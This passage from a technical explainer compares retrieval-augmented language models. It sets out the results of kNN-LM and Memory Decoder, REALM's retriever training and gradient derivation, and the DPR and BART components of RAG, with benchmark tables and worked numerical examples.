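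These tests used a small model, one store of about 100 million tokens and only Wikipedia text. Wang and colleagues also kept the λ and temperature that worked well for perplexity, and settings chosen for writing might work better.

### Does it answer questions better?

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, used stronger models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 7 to 8 billion weights each. They built one store from 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another from 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. Each store lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other kind. With Llama-2, for example, the Wikipedia store lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74 but raised it on mathematics from 7.90 to 8.75.

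They then tested the models on two kinds of task. In the nine "memory-intensive" datasets, the model has to choose a label, such as whether a film review is positive or what a news story is about. The eleven "reasoning" datasets range from trivia and school science to arithmetic. (The paper says there are 22 datasets, but its results list 20.) The averages below are simple means of the reported scores, with and without the Wikipedia store.

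| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Average change, memory tasks | Average change, reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.63 → 9.74 | +0.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.70 → 9.32 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.72 → 9.29 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The averages support a weaker conclusion than Geng and colleagues', which is that kNN-LM helps with memory and hurts reasoning. The average benefit on memory tasks is close to zero, with larger gains only on particular datasets or with the better of the two stores. Cao and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-2 on the same nine datasets, where kNN-LM averaged 67.2 and the model alone 67.5. The losses on reasoning are also small on average but more consistent, and a few are substantial. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama-2's score fell from 14.8 to 12.1 with the Wikipedia store and to 13.5 with the mathematics store.

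In the following errors, the neighbours misled kNN-LM by supplying a word that fit the sentence but didn't answer the question. Llama-2 or its peers could answer "Tesco" without retrieval when asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, but the datastore contained "Supermarket giant" followed by "Asda", and kNN-LM answered "Asda". Another question asked which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The neighbours were all sentences about *Stargate*, and kNN-LM named a co-star instead of Don S. Davis, the right answer. When a question asked how many instruments someone had, the search found sentences in which a number came next, such as one about the time needed to finish a set of tasks. kNN-LM answered 10, but the correct answer was 11.

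The neighbours' grammatical fit also matters in Liu and Kim's tests of grammatical judgment, where the improvement came mainly from retrieved sentences with the same construction as the test sentence. Searching by word meaning alone mostly didn't help, and often made the judgments worse.

Better search would solve part of the problem. Geng and colleagues built stores from each dataset's own training and test questions, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 55.8% to 95.6%. On Natural Questions the score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 23.6 to 46.4. On HotpotQA, where a question usually requires facts from two articles, it rose from 25.1 to 49.9. Perplexity improved far more, falling from 158 to 8 on HotpotQA. Even when the right answer is among the neighbours,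 the model can choose a wrong one that more neighbours support.

Geng and colleagues searched for the λ that gave the highest probability to correct answers on OpenBookQA and HotpotQA. With the ordinary Wikipedia store, the best value was close to zero, which effectively switches retrieval off, so a poor choice of λ does not explain the poor results. They acknowledge that a much larger store or a larger model could change the results. Their store held 610 million tokens, about a fifth as many as the largest one Khandelwal and colleagues had used.

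### Why rare words are hard to retrieve

Nishida and colleagues also traced why kNN-LM helps with common tokens but not with rare ones. A search for 1,024 neighbours almost always finds the right token at least once if that token occurs at least 100,000 times in the store, but misses it more than half the time if it occurs fewer than ten times. "FreeBSD", an operating system, occurs six times. Where it was the correct next token, GPT-2 XL alone gave it an average probability of 0.32, and the neighbours gave it 0.03. For "song", which occurs 67,141 times, the neighbours gave a higher probability than GPT-2 XL, 0.53 against 0.42.

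A token with six entries can fill at most six of the 1,024 neighbour places, and other tokens fill the rest. Searching for more neighbours makes finding the right token more likely but also adds more wrong ones. Rare tokens' entries are also scattered: for most tokens with fewer than ten entries, an entry's nearest neighbour usually belongs to a different token. Compressing the vectors makes this worse because compression is less accurate for rare tokens, although compression error correlated only weakly with poor prediction (−0.20).

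Rare *contexts* didn't benefit especially either. Retrieval had much the same effect whether the preceding three words were common or unusual.

Nishida and colleagues tested only GPT-2 models with fairly small stores. They compared average probabilities, which give less weight than perplexity does to tokens the model considered very unlikely. Their result also concerns words that are rare in the store, but the large gains on legal text in He and colleagues' experiments suggest that retrieval can help with words that are rare in the network's training text and common in a specialist store.

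### Training a network to imitate the neighbours

Cao and colleagues train Memory Decoder, the small network that replaces the store, to reduce this loss, in which p_mem is the network's own prediction:

loss = β · Σ p_kNN(y) · ln( p_kNN(y) / p_mem(y) ) + (1 − β) · ( −ln p_mem(true next token) )

The sum over the tokens y that the neighbours suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows when the network gives too little probability to tokens the neighbours favour. The other term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, and β was 0.5.

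In the invented "Carmen" example, the neighbours give "Carmen" 0.77, "opera" 0.21 and "suite" 0.03. If the small network gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.07 and the ordinary loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. With equal weights, the combined loss is 0.29. The ordinary loss alone would only push the probability of "Carmen" towards 1. The divergence also trains the network to match the neighbours' probabilities, which make "opera" a reasonable guess and "suite" a poor one.

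This worked well for small models on WikiText-103, as the perplexities in the last section show. For larger ones, training the whole model further on the same text lowered perplexity more, to 10.16 for GPT-2 XL, compared with 10.93 with Memory Decoder. But further training also lowered the average score on the nine labelling tasks from 67.5 to 60.8, while Memory Decoder raised it to 69.8. About three-quarters of that rise came from a single dataset, on which the score went from 41 to 57.

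Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, repeated the method with networks of up to 6.9 billion weights and a text collection of 207 billion tokens. To compute the targets, they had to search a store with one entry per token, once for each entry. They shortened each vector from 4,096 numbers to 256, divided the index among many graphics processors, and saved only the tokens with a meaningful probability, about 65 per context from a vocabulary of 50,304.

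They attached the trained networks, which they call memories, to Pythia, a family of open research models, and averaged the scores on 17 benchmarks.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Size of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 29.86 | 37.34 | 6.9 billion |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.76 | 34.36 | 1.4 billion |
| Pythia-2.8B | 33.89 | 35.49 | 2.8 billion |
| Pythia-6.9B | 36.30 | 37.79 | 6.9 billion |
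| Pythia-12B | 37.24 | – | – |

Wei and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which a model with 7.3 billion weights in total slightly outperforms one with 12 billion. But nearly all the weights belong to the memory, which is itself a full language model. It started from the trained weights of Pythia-6.9B, which scores 36.30 alone, and then trained on another 300 billion tokens. A fairer comparison would be with Pythia-6.9B after the same amount of additional ordinary training.

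They did make that kind of comparison for specialised memories with 1.7 billion weights, attached to a Qwen3 model of the same size. On a biology benchmark the model scored 5.4 alone, 13.0 with a network trained in the ordinary way on the same text, and 23.2 with one trained to imitate the neighbours' predictions. On Chinese law the scores were 26.9, 29.1 and 30.8. So the advantage of training on the neighbours' predictions holds for larger networks too. Some of it may come from the larger, 4-billion-weight model that produced the store's vectors, since small networks often learn well from the outputs of larger ones.

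Unlike kNN-LM, these memories didn't make reasoning worse. When the memory was as large as the model, scores rose in 47 of the 51 combinations of benchmark and model size, with the biggest gains on questions about facts. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell slightly at all three model sizes. Wei and colleagues also tuned the memory's share of the prediction for each benchmark that had validation data, while Geng and colleagues used one setting for every task. Tuning limits the damage a memory can do where it isn't useful.

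Once the store is turned into weights, its facts no longer have a source attached, and nobody can edit them directly. The network can still reproduce text from its training data, however. When Wei and colleagues gave the biology memory the first eight tokens of an answer, it reproduced the next 16 exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for an ordinarily trained network. When they hid a four-word phrase, it restored the phrase in 56.5% of cases, compared with 22.6%. They present this as a strength, but it is a drawback if the text is private or under copyright.

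*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) restored the ability to add facts by bringing back a small store, a list of questions and answers that anyone running the system can extend. The system looks up each new question once and copies the stored answer if a classifier judges the match reliable. Separately, it combines the predictions of a frozen language model with those of two networks trained to imitate retrieval. One network takes the language model's internal vector as input, and the other reads the text itself. A third, very small network, the router, sets the weight of each of the three predictions for every token, based on how confident the language model is and how much the predictions differ.

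On WikiText-103, one imitating network with a fixed share lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 large from 10.45 to 9.58. Letting the router choose the share for each token brought no gain in that test, with a perplexity of 9.61. Adding the other imitating network lowered perplexity to 9.37. On five question-answering benchmarks, the full system raised the average score of Mistral-7B from 32.1 to 37.1 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 33.2 to 36.8. Much of this gain probably came from the list, which held questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets. In a separate test on three benchmarks, the list raised scores by about 8 to 9 points.

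The list helped far less when Lu and colleagues put it under the router's control, adding only about one point. The router had trained while the list was empty or nearly empty, and had learned not to use it.

The full system produced 35 tokens per second, compared with 53 for the language model alone and 9 for kNN-LM. New entries took effect at once. After Lu and colleagues added 200 facts that the models had got wrong, Llama answered all 200 questions correctly and Mistral answered 199, though the test questions were worded exactly like the stored ones. Only one of 400 answers to other questions changed. The system picks a single entry for each question, so it is more likely to copy a wrong one as the number of entries grows. Lu and colleagues recommend the system for targeted updates rather than for very large stores.

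## How does REALM learn which documents to retrieve?

REALM trains its search, unlike kNN-LM, whose search uses vectors from a network trained only to predict the next word. Ordinary text has no labels showing which Wikipedia passage would help with which sentence, so Guu and colleagues used the fill-in-the-blank task as an indirect test of each passage. Training raises a passage's score for a sentence if the passage makes the missing word easier to predict than other passages do, and lowers the score if it makes the word harder to predict.

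In a plain-language account from August 2020, Guu and colleagues give the example "We paid twenty __ at the Buckingham Palace gift shop", where the missing word is "pounds". A passage that describes Buckingham Palace as the monarch's London residence helps fill the blank because it places the shop in Britain, even though it doesn't mention money. A passage about British currency would also help, although it shares almost no words with the sentence.

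### Retrieve, then predict

REALM splits each prediction into two steps. Given an input x, it retrieves a passage z, then uses both to predict the output y. During pre-training, x is a sentence with some words hidden and y is the hidden words. When the model later trains to answer questions, x is a question and y is its answer. The probability of y is a sum over all the passages in the store:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x)

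REALM's prediction is an average of the reader's predictions for each passage, weighted by how likely the retriever is to pick that passage. The retrieved passage, z, is called a latent variable because the training data has no labels for which passage is the right one.

The retriever consists of two networks with BERT's design. One encodes the input and the other encodes a passage together with its article's title, and each produces a vector of 128 numbers. The relevance score f(x, z) is the inner product of the two vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

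p(z | x) = exp f(x, z) / Σ exp f(x, z′) over all passages z′

Because the encoders work separately, REALM can compute the passage vectors in advance, but each encoder has to summarise its text without any information from the other text. A third network, the reader, takes the input and a passage joined into one sequence, so its prediction can draw on any word of either. Running the reader on every passage in the store would be far too slow, so REALM runs it only on the few that the retriever ranks highest.

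During pre-training, the reader predicts the hidden words much as BERT does. To answer questions, it scores spans of the passage using the vectors of their first and last tokens, and adds up the scores of all the spans that match the answer. REALM can therefore answer only with text that appears in a retrieved passage.

The store was a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into just over 13 million passages of up to 288 word pieces. Summing over all of them at each step would be impractical, so Guu and colleagues summed over the eight highest-ranked candidates in pre-training and used five passages to answer questions. The shorter sum is a good approximation if nearly all the other passages have probabilities close to zero. The softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so maximum inner product search finds the highest-ranked passages directly.

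### The learning signal

Training adjusts the weights of all the networks to raise log p(y | x), the log-probability of the correct output. To find out what this does to the retriever, Guu and colleagues worked out the gradient, written ∇, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. The retriever's weights affect only p(z | x), so

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · ∇p(z | x) / p(y | x)

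Two substitutions simplify this. The gradient ∇p(z | x) equals p(z | x) · ∇ log p(z | x), and by Bayes' rule p(y | z, x) · p(z | x) / p(y | x) equals p(z | y, x), the probability of the passage once the answer is known. This gives

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(z | y, x) · ∇ log p(z | x)

For a softmax, ∇ log p(z | x) is ∇f(x, z) minus the average of ∇f over all passages, weighted by their retrieval probabilities. Collecting the terms for each passage gives

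∇ log p(y | x) = Σ [ p(z | y, x) − p(z | x) ] · ∇f(x, z) = Σ r(z) · ∇f(x, z)

with

r(z) = [ p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1 ] · p(z | x)

The multiplier r(z) determines how strongly a training step pushes a passage's score up or down. It is positive, so the score rises, exactly when the reader gives the correct answer a higher probability with that passage than it does on average over the retrieved passages. The score falls when the probability is below that average.

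Here is an invented example with three passages.

| Passage | Retrieval probability p(z \| x) | Probability of the right answer p(y \| z, x) | Update r(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.14 |

The overall probability of the right answer is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.31. For B, the multiplier is (0.8 / 0.31 − 1) × 0.3 = 0.47. A and C are equally unhelpful, but A's score falls further because its retrieval probability was higher. If the three scores moved by these amounts, the retrieval probabilities would become 0.35, 0.48 and 0.17, and the probability of the right answer would rise from 0.31 to 0.43. In practice the step changes the encoders' weights, so it also shifts the scores of passages that resemble A, B and C.

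If one passage makes the right answer certain and all the others make it impossible, the gradient is the same as if someone had labelled that passage as correct. When several passages help a little, the gradient spreads the credit among them.

A prediction by the trained model shows how the average works. The model had to fill in the missing word "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass "because 3 is a ___ prime". BERT gave the word a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. REALM retrieved a passage explaining that a polygon with 257 sides can be constructed in the same way because 257 is a Fermat prime. With this passage, the reader gave "Fermat" a probability of 1.0 after rounding. The average over all eight candidates was 0.129, so most of the retrieval probability must have gone to passages that didn't help. In training, an example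 like this would sharply increase the Fermat passage's score.

### Keeping the index up to date

Every training step changes the weights of the passage encoder, which puts all 13 million stored vectors slightly out of date. Recomputing them after each step would make training impractically slow.

Guu and colleagues instead ran two jobs in parallel. The trainer sent a copy of its current weights to an index builder and continued training with the old index. The builder embedded every passage with the copied weights and sent back a new index. Each cycle took about 500 training steps, so the passage vectors were about 500 steps behind the encoder when a new index arrived and about 1,000 steps behind when it was replaced.

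The lag does limited harm because REALM uses the old vectors only to choose the top candidates. It then re-embeds those few passages with the current weights and uses the new vectors to compute p(z | x) and its gradient. An outdated index can make the search miss a good passage, but the passages it finds still get correct scores.

When training REALM on questions, Guu and colleagues used an index built once after pre-training and did not refresh it. They froze the passage encoder but continued to train the question encoder. They did this for simplicity and noted that refreshing the index might have improved the results.

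### Making the blanks worth looking up

The gradient is useful only if retrieval affects the prediction. Guu and colleagues found four additions to pre-training that help ensure this.

One technique REALM uses is salient span masking. It hides names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", which usually take outside knowledge to restore, whereas BERT hides tokens at random. A separate network trained to recognise names finds the names, and a simple text pattern finds the dates.

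Some names are still easy to guess from the sentence, so Guu and colleagues added an empty "null document" to the retrieved passages, which the retriever can select when no passage is needed. They also used it to measure how useful a real passage is, by subtracting the log-probability of the right answer with the null document from its log-probability with the passage. This difference rose steadily during pre-training, and it predicted how well the model would later answer questions better than the model's overall log-likelihood did.

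When the training sentences and the document store both come from Wikipedia, the store contains each original sentence with nothing hidden. The reader could copy the missing word from it, and training would strongly reward the retriever for finding exact copies instead of learning other kinds of relevance. REALM therefore leaves out the passage that the sentence came from.

The last addition addresses a problem at the start of training. If the encoders begin with poor vectors, the retrieved passages are unrelated to the input, and the reader learns to ignore them. It then gives the answer the same probability with every passage, so in the gradient formula p(y | z, x) equals p(y | x) and r(z) is zero for every passage. Without a gradient, the retriever can't learn to find better passages.

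### The inverse cloze task

REALM's solution to this problem comes from ORQA, an earlier question-answering system that Lee, Chang and Toutanova introduced in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019). ORQA already had the two encoders and the sum over retrieved passages, but it learned from question-answer pairs, without REALM's pre-training on hidden words. To give the retriever a reasonable starting point, Lee and colleagues first trained it on a task that needs no labels.

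In a cloze test, the reader fills in words missing from a text. In the inverse cloze task, the retriever gets a sentence taken from a passage and has to pick out the text that surrounded it from 4,096 candidates processed together. Lee and colleagues give the example of a passage about zebras, from which they remove the sentence "They are generally slower than horses, but their great stamina helps them outrun predators." The sentence doesn't contain the word "zebra", so matching words isn't enough.

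Matching words is still useful in real searches, so Lee and colleagues left the sentence in its passage in 10% of the examples. When they always removed it, accuracy on the Natural Questions development set fell by almost 10 points. When they never removed it, the retriever learned little except to look for identical text, so accuracy fell by 6 points, to about the level of BM25.

After this warm start, the search found at least one passage containing the answer for more than 90% of the training questions. Lee and colleagues expected that with random starting weights, they would have had to discard almost all of the questions because the search would have found no such passage. They also considered the passage encoder good enough to freeze, and trained only the question encoder and the reader on questions. REALM uses the same warm start but then keeps training both encoders.

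ORQA also shows where learned retrieval has an advantage. With the same type of reader, it beat BM25 by 33.3 to 26.5 on Natural Questions, where the questions came from people looking for information. BM25 led by 47.1 to 45.0 on TriviaQA and by 33.2 to 20.2 on SQuAD, whose question writers could see the source paragraph. People who already know the answer tend to use words in the question that point to it, and a vector of 128 numbers can't record every word. For example, ORQA confused the publication date of one *Diary of a Wimpy Kid* book with that of another in the series. Guu and colleagues tested REALM only on questions whose writers didn't know the answer. These questions are more realistic, but they are also the kind on which ORQA did well.

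### Results

The table gives exact-match scores. CuratedTrec is a small set of questions from the logs of older search sites.

| System | Weights | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with a BERT reader | 110 million | 26.5 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| ORQA | 330 million | 33.3 | 36.4 | 30.1 |
| T5-11B, no retrieval | 11.3 billion | 34.5 | 37.4 | – |
| REALM, pre-trained on Wikipedia | 330 million | 39.2 | 40.2 | 46.8 |
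| REALM, pre-trained on news | 330 million | 40.4 | 40.7 | 42.9 |

The comparison with ORQA is the most informative because the two systems are the same size and are fine-tuned (later trained on questions) in the same way. REALM's gain of 7.1 points on Natural Questions therefore comes from its pre-training. Whether the pre-training text is Wikipedia or news seems to matter little. The two versions differ by 1.2 points on Natural Questions, or about 43 of its 3,610 test questions, and the version that scores lower there scores higher on CuratedTrec.

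REALM also beat T5-11B with about a thirtieth of the weights, though the size of its lead depends on which T5 result is used. Guu and colleagues took the T5 score of 34.5 from work still in progress. Roberts and colleagues later published scores of 32.6 and, after extra training on hidden names and dates, an idea REALM also uses, about 35 to 36. In August 2020, Guu and colleagues put REALM's lead at almost 4 points. The weight count also excludes REALM's store, though its vectors, at 128 numbers per passage, take up less than 7 gigabytes uncompressed.

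Guu and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The scores below are on the Natural Questions development set. Recall, measured before any training on questions, is the share of questions whose answer appeared in the top five passages.

| Version | Exact match | Recall in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM's retriever, ORQA's reader | 37.4 | 38.5 |
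| ORQA's retriever, REALM's reader | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| ORQA | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Hiding random runs of words | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Hiding random tokens | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Index 30 times staler | 28.7 | 15.1 |

Pre-training raised the retriever's recall from 13.9% to 38.5%. The better retriever alone adds 6.1 points to ORQA's score, out of REALM's total gain of 6.9. The improved reader alone adds 4.0 points, so the two gains overlap.

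When REALM hides random tokens during pre-training, as BERT does, it scores only one point higher than ORQA. The benefit of joint pre-training therefore depends heavily on hiding words that are worth looking up. It also depends on a fresh index. When the index is refreshed thirty times less often, about every 15,000 steps or 13 times in the whole run, REALM scores lower than ORQA, which had none of this pre-training. Guu and colleagues suspected that refreshing more often than every 500 steps might improve on their main result.

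REALM's design could score higher than its published results suggest. In *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM*, Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021) repeated the fine-tuning and got 39.4 on the Natural Questions test set, close to the original 40.4. They noticed that REALM had trained on one question at a time on a single graphics card, with approximate search. Using batches of 16 questions, exact search and ten passages instead of five raised the score to 42.8, with no change to the model. Adding human labels for the right passages raised it to 43.2, and giving the reader 100 passages at test time raised it to 44.8, level with systems about three times the size.

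After fine-tuning, the answer appeared in REALM's top five passages for 63.9% of the development questions, but REALM answered only 35.6% correctly. The reader therefore had much room for improvement, though less than the full gap, because some of those passages would have contained the answer only by coincidence.

### When the signal misleads

The multiplier r(z) depends only on how probable the right answer becomes, so it doesn't separate passages that support the answer from passages that merely contain it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the question is how many districts Alabama has and the answer is "seven". A passage about the state's seven congressional districts supports the answer. Another passage mentions that Alabama is one of seven states that tax food in a certain way. If the reader picks "seven" from that passage, it gets the question right for the wrong reason, and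 the retriever still gets credit for finding the passage.

The problem is greater in fine-tuning than in pre-training. At that stage, ORQA and REALM add an extra training signal that takes little compute. It treats any of the top 5,000 passages that contains the answer as a good one, without using the reader model. For a question about which president supported creating the Environmental Protection Agency, Balachandran and colleagues found a passage about Richard Nixon's electoral strategy in the South, which contains the right name but nothing about the agency. Still, the harm seems limited, at least on Natural Questions. When they added human labels for the right passages to their improved training set-up, the score rose by only 0.4 points, probably because correct passages turn up often enough to outweigh the accidental ones.

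The signal fails more seriously when an input has many acceptable outputs. In a conversation about a city, for example, a good reply could mention its food or its history, but the training data records only one reply. If that reply was about history, a relevant passage about food doesn't help predict it, so the passage's score falls. The generator also has to produce the reply about history from the passage about food, which trains it to ignore retrieved passages.

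REALM's training objective sums over only the top retrieved passages, so training does not directly raise the score of a passage outside that set, however useful it would have been. *Hindsight* (Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) trained a retriever and generator with the same kind of sum on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia. The passage behind the recorded reply was among the top ten in only 52.8% of cases, and among the top 100 in only 55.8%.

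Paranjape and colleagues' remedy was a second retriever, used only in training, that sees the recorded reply as well as the conversation. It found the right passage in its top ten 88.4% of the time. Training the ordinary retriever and the generator on its choices raised the ordinary retriever's success rate from 52.8% to 63.9%. The generator also used more of the passages' wording, though they point out that this doesn't make a reply correct. On a set of search questions with written-out answers, the same remedy improved retrieval by only about one point, from 53.2% to 54.4%. REALM's signal thus works best on short factual answers, the kind of task Guu and colleagues tested.

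Summing over only the top passages also biases training, because the gradient differs from that of the full sum. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, reduced this bias by drawing passages at random from a retriever that is given the answer, then accepting or rejecting each one based on how well it explains the answer. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, this raised exact match from 50.5 to 51.1 on Natural Questions and from 72.8 to 75.2 on TriviaQA. These gains are modest, so the simple sum is a reasonable choice for questions with short answers.

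### What joint training costs

REALM's pre-training ran for 200,000 steps on 64 of Google's TPU chips, while another 16 computed passage vectors for the index. These 16 chips refreshed the index every 500 steps, so they embedded the whole store about 400 times, or more than 5 billion passages in total.

Hongyu Cao and colleagues found that rebuilding the index takes much longer with a larger store. With 68,000 passages, a rebuild took less than two minutes, and rebuilding every 100 steps raised the share of questions for which the right passage ranked first from 39% to 48% under the ordinary top-passage sum. With 24 million Wikipedia passages, one rebuild took six hours on four graphics cards. At one rebuild every 100 steps, a run of 20,000 steps would have needed 1,200 hours, or 50 days, for rebuilding alone. They rebuilt the index every 2,000 to 5,000 steps instead, which brought hardly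 any benefit.

Joint training does improve accuracy when enough hardware is available. In *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021) kept REALM's warm start, hidden names and refresh every 500 steps, but used a reader that processes 50 passages together. Their system, trained on 16 graphics cards, scored 52.5 on Natural Questions, compared with 50.4 for their best system of the same design with a separately trained retriever and reader. Joint training therefore added about two points, and most of the improvement over REALM's 40.4 came from other changes, such as reading many passages at once.

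Joint training also made the retriever's starting point less important. Sachan and colleagues compared a retriever that had never seen labelled passages with one that had trained on them. Before joint training, the answer appeared in the top 50 passages for 66.4% of questions with the first retriever and 82.3% with the second. Afterwards, both reached 86.3%. For a language or subject without labelled passages, being able to start without them may matter more than the two points.

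Later researchers have tried to train retrieval without rebuilding a large index. *Revela* (2025) lets a language model draw on the other texts in the same training batch, weighted by the retriever's scores, so predicting the next word trains the retriever without searching the whole store. *CLaRa* (2025) compresses each document into vectors, freezes them, and trains the query side and the generator together. *Search From the Start* (2026) inserts search queries into the training text, and the model learns to write queries by predicting them. Training skips the retrieved words so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce them. RAG, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a simpler method. It never updates its document encoder, so its index stays valid throughout training.

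## How does Lewis et al.'s RAG differ from REALM and kNN-LM?

RAG combines two separately pre-trained networks, a retriever called DPR and a text generator called BART. REALM's retriever and reader were trained together on 80 TPU chips before any training on questions. Lewis and colleagues skipped that stage and trained RAG directly on each task with eight graphics cards. This was possible partly because DPR had already been trained on labelled examples of which passage answers which question, which REALM did not use.

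### The retriever: DPR

In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) gave DPR the same two-encoder design as REALM's retriever, but with vectors of 768 numbers instead of 128. They wanted it to match "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" to a sentence about the actor who played "the villain Sauron", which BM25 would probably miss.

For each training question, DPR needs one passage that answers it and several that don't. Writing q for the question's vector, p⁺ for the right passage's and p⁻ for a wrong one's, the loss is

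loss = −ln [ exp(q · p⁺) / ( exp(q · p⁺) + Σ exp(q · p⁻) ) ]

The loss is close to zero when the right passage scores far above all the wrong ones. More wrong passages, or negatives, make the task harder and the training better, but embedding each of them takes computation. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore used in-batch negatives. In a batch of 128 questions, the negatives for each question are the right passages for the other 127. The program embeds only 128 questions and 128 passages, and one matrix multiplication gives all 16,384 scores.

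Most in-batch negatives are easy to reject because they are about something else. Karpukhin and colleagues added one difficult negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that doesn't contain the answer. All the questions in a batch share these, so each question has 127 ordinary negatives and 128 difficult ones, or 255 in total. They measured the share of questions in the Natural Questions development set that had an answer in the top five passages. Seven negatives drawn from the whole training set gave 42.6%, and seven from the same batch gave 51.1%. Using 127 from the same batch raised this to 55.8%, and adding the difficult negatives raised it to 65.8%.

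For Natural Questions, the labels came from human annotators, who had marked the Wikipedia text that held the answer. TriviaQA has no such marks, so Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer string, and dropped the question if none of the top 100 did. A passage chosen this way may contain the answer only by coincidence, but this seems to do little harm, since the same method lowered retrieval accuracy on Natural Questions by about one point. DPR also beat BM25 with only 1,000 training questions.

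With full training, DPR retrieved an answer in its top 20 passages for 78.4% of Natural Questions test questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%, and had also beaten ORQA there. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) confirmed DPR's results but obtained better BM25 results on every dataset than Karpukhin and colleagues had, so the original comparison somewhat exaggerated DPR's lead.

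DPR, combined with a reader that extracts answers, scored 41.5 on Natural Questions, slightly above REALM's 40.4. Karpukhin and colleagues trained the retriever and the reader separately for that result. When they trained the two jointly, as in ORQA, the score was 39.8.

### The generator and the fixed index

BART-large has about 400 million weights. It reads a whole input and then writes an output token by token, which it learned to do by restoring damaged text. RAG joins a retrieved passage to the question and gives BART the combined text as input. The store is the December 2018 Wikipedia that REALM also used, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words.

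Fine-tuning RAG updates only BART and the query encoder, about 516 million weights. The document encoder and the index stay fixed, so the passages have to be embedded and indexed only once. This saves a lot of computation, because Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.8 hours on eight GPUs to embed the 21 million passages and another 8.5 hours to build the index.

The query encoder learns from the same signal as in REALM. Lewis and colleagues fine-tune it without direct supervision on which document to retrieve. As they acknowledge, however, DPR had earlier been trained on labelled passages from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two of the four question sets on which they tested RAG.

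The signal doesn't work for every task. In early experiments on writing stories, the retriever "collapsed" and returned the same documents for every input. BART then learned to ignore them, and RAG did no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues suggest that stories need fewer facts, or that long outputs give the retriever a weaker signal. Adding REALM's empty "null document" did not improve RAG. On one task, RAG learned to retrieve the same set of passages instead whenever retrieval was unlikely to help with a question.

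### RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token

Lewis and colleagues built two versions of RAG, which differ in where they average over the retrieved passages. RAG-Sequence assumes that one passage is responsible for the whole output. It computes the probability of the complete output y for each passage z, then takes the weighted average:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · Π p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here Σ adds over the top k passages and Π multiplies over the tokens of the output. RAG-Token reverses the two operations. It averages the passages' predictions for each token, then multiplies the results:

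p(y | x) ≈ Π Σ p(z | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

In an invented example, the output has two tokens and the search returns two passages.

| Passage | Retrieval probability | Probability of first token | Probability of second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

RAG-Sequence gives this output a probability of

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.108 + 0.036 = 0.144

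and RAG-Token gives it

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.58 × 0.48 = 0.278

Neither passage supports both tokens, but RAG-Token can take the first token from A and the second from B because it applies the weights 0.6 and 0.4 afresh at every token. In RAG-Sequence, the first token in effect changes the weights. Passage A contributes 0.54 of that token's 0.58 probability, so it carries 93% of the weight from then on, and B's good prediction of the second token has little effect.

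RAG-Token has no such advantage when a single passage supports the whole output. If both tokens had a probability of 0.9 given A and 0.1 given B, RAG-Sequence would assign the output a probability of 0.49 and RAG-Token only 0.34.

Lewis and colleagues illustrate the mixing by having RAG-Token write a *Jeopardy!* clue, a statement from which a player has to guess a name. For the answer "Hemingway", the model wrote a clue that mentions both *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. One of the five retrieved passages named the first novel and another named the second. They calculated how much of each token's probability came from each passage. The passage about *The Sun Also Rises* dominated at the word "Sun", and the one naming *A Farewell to Arms* dominated at the start of that title.

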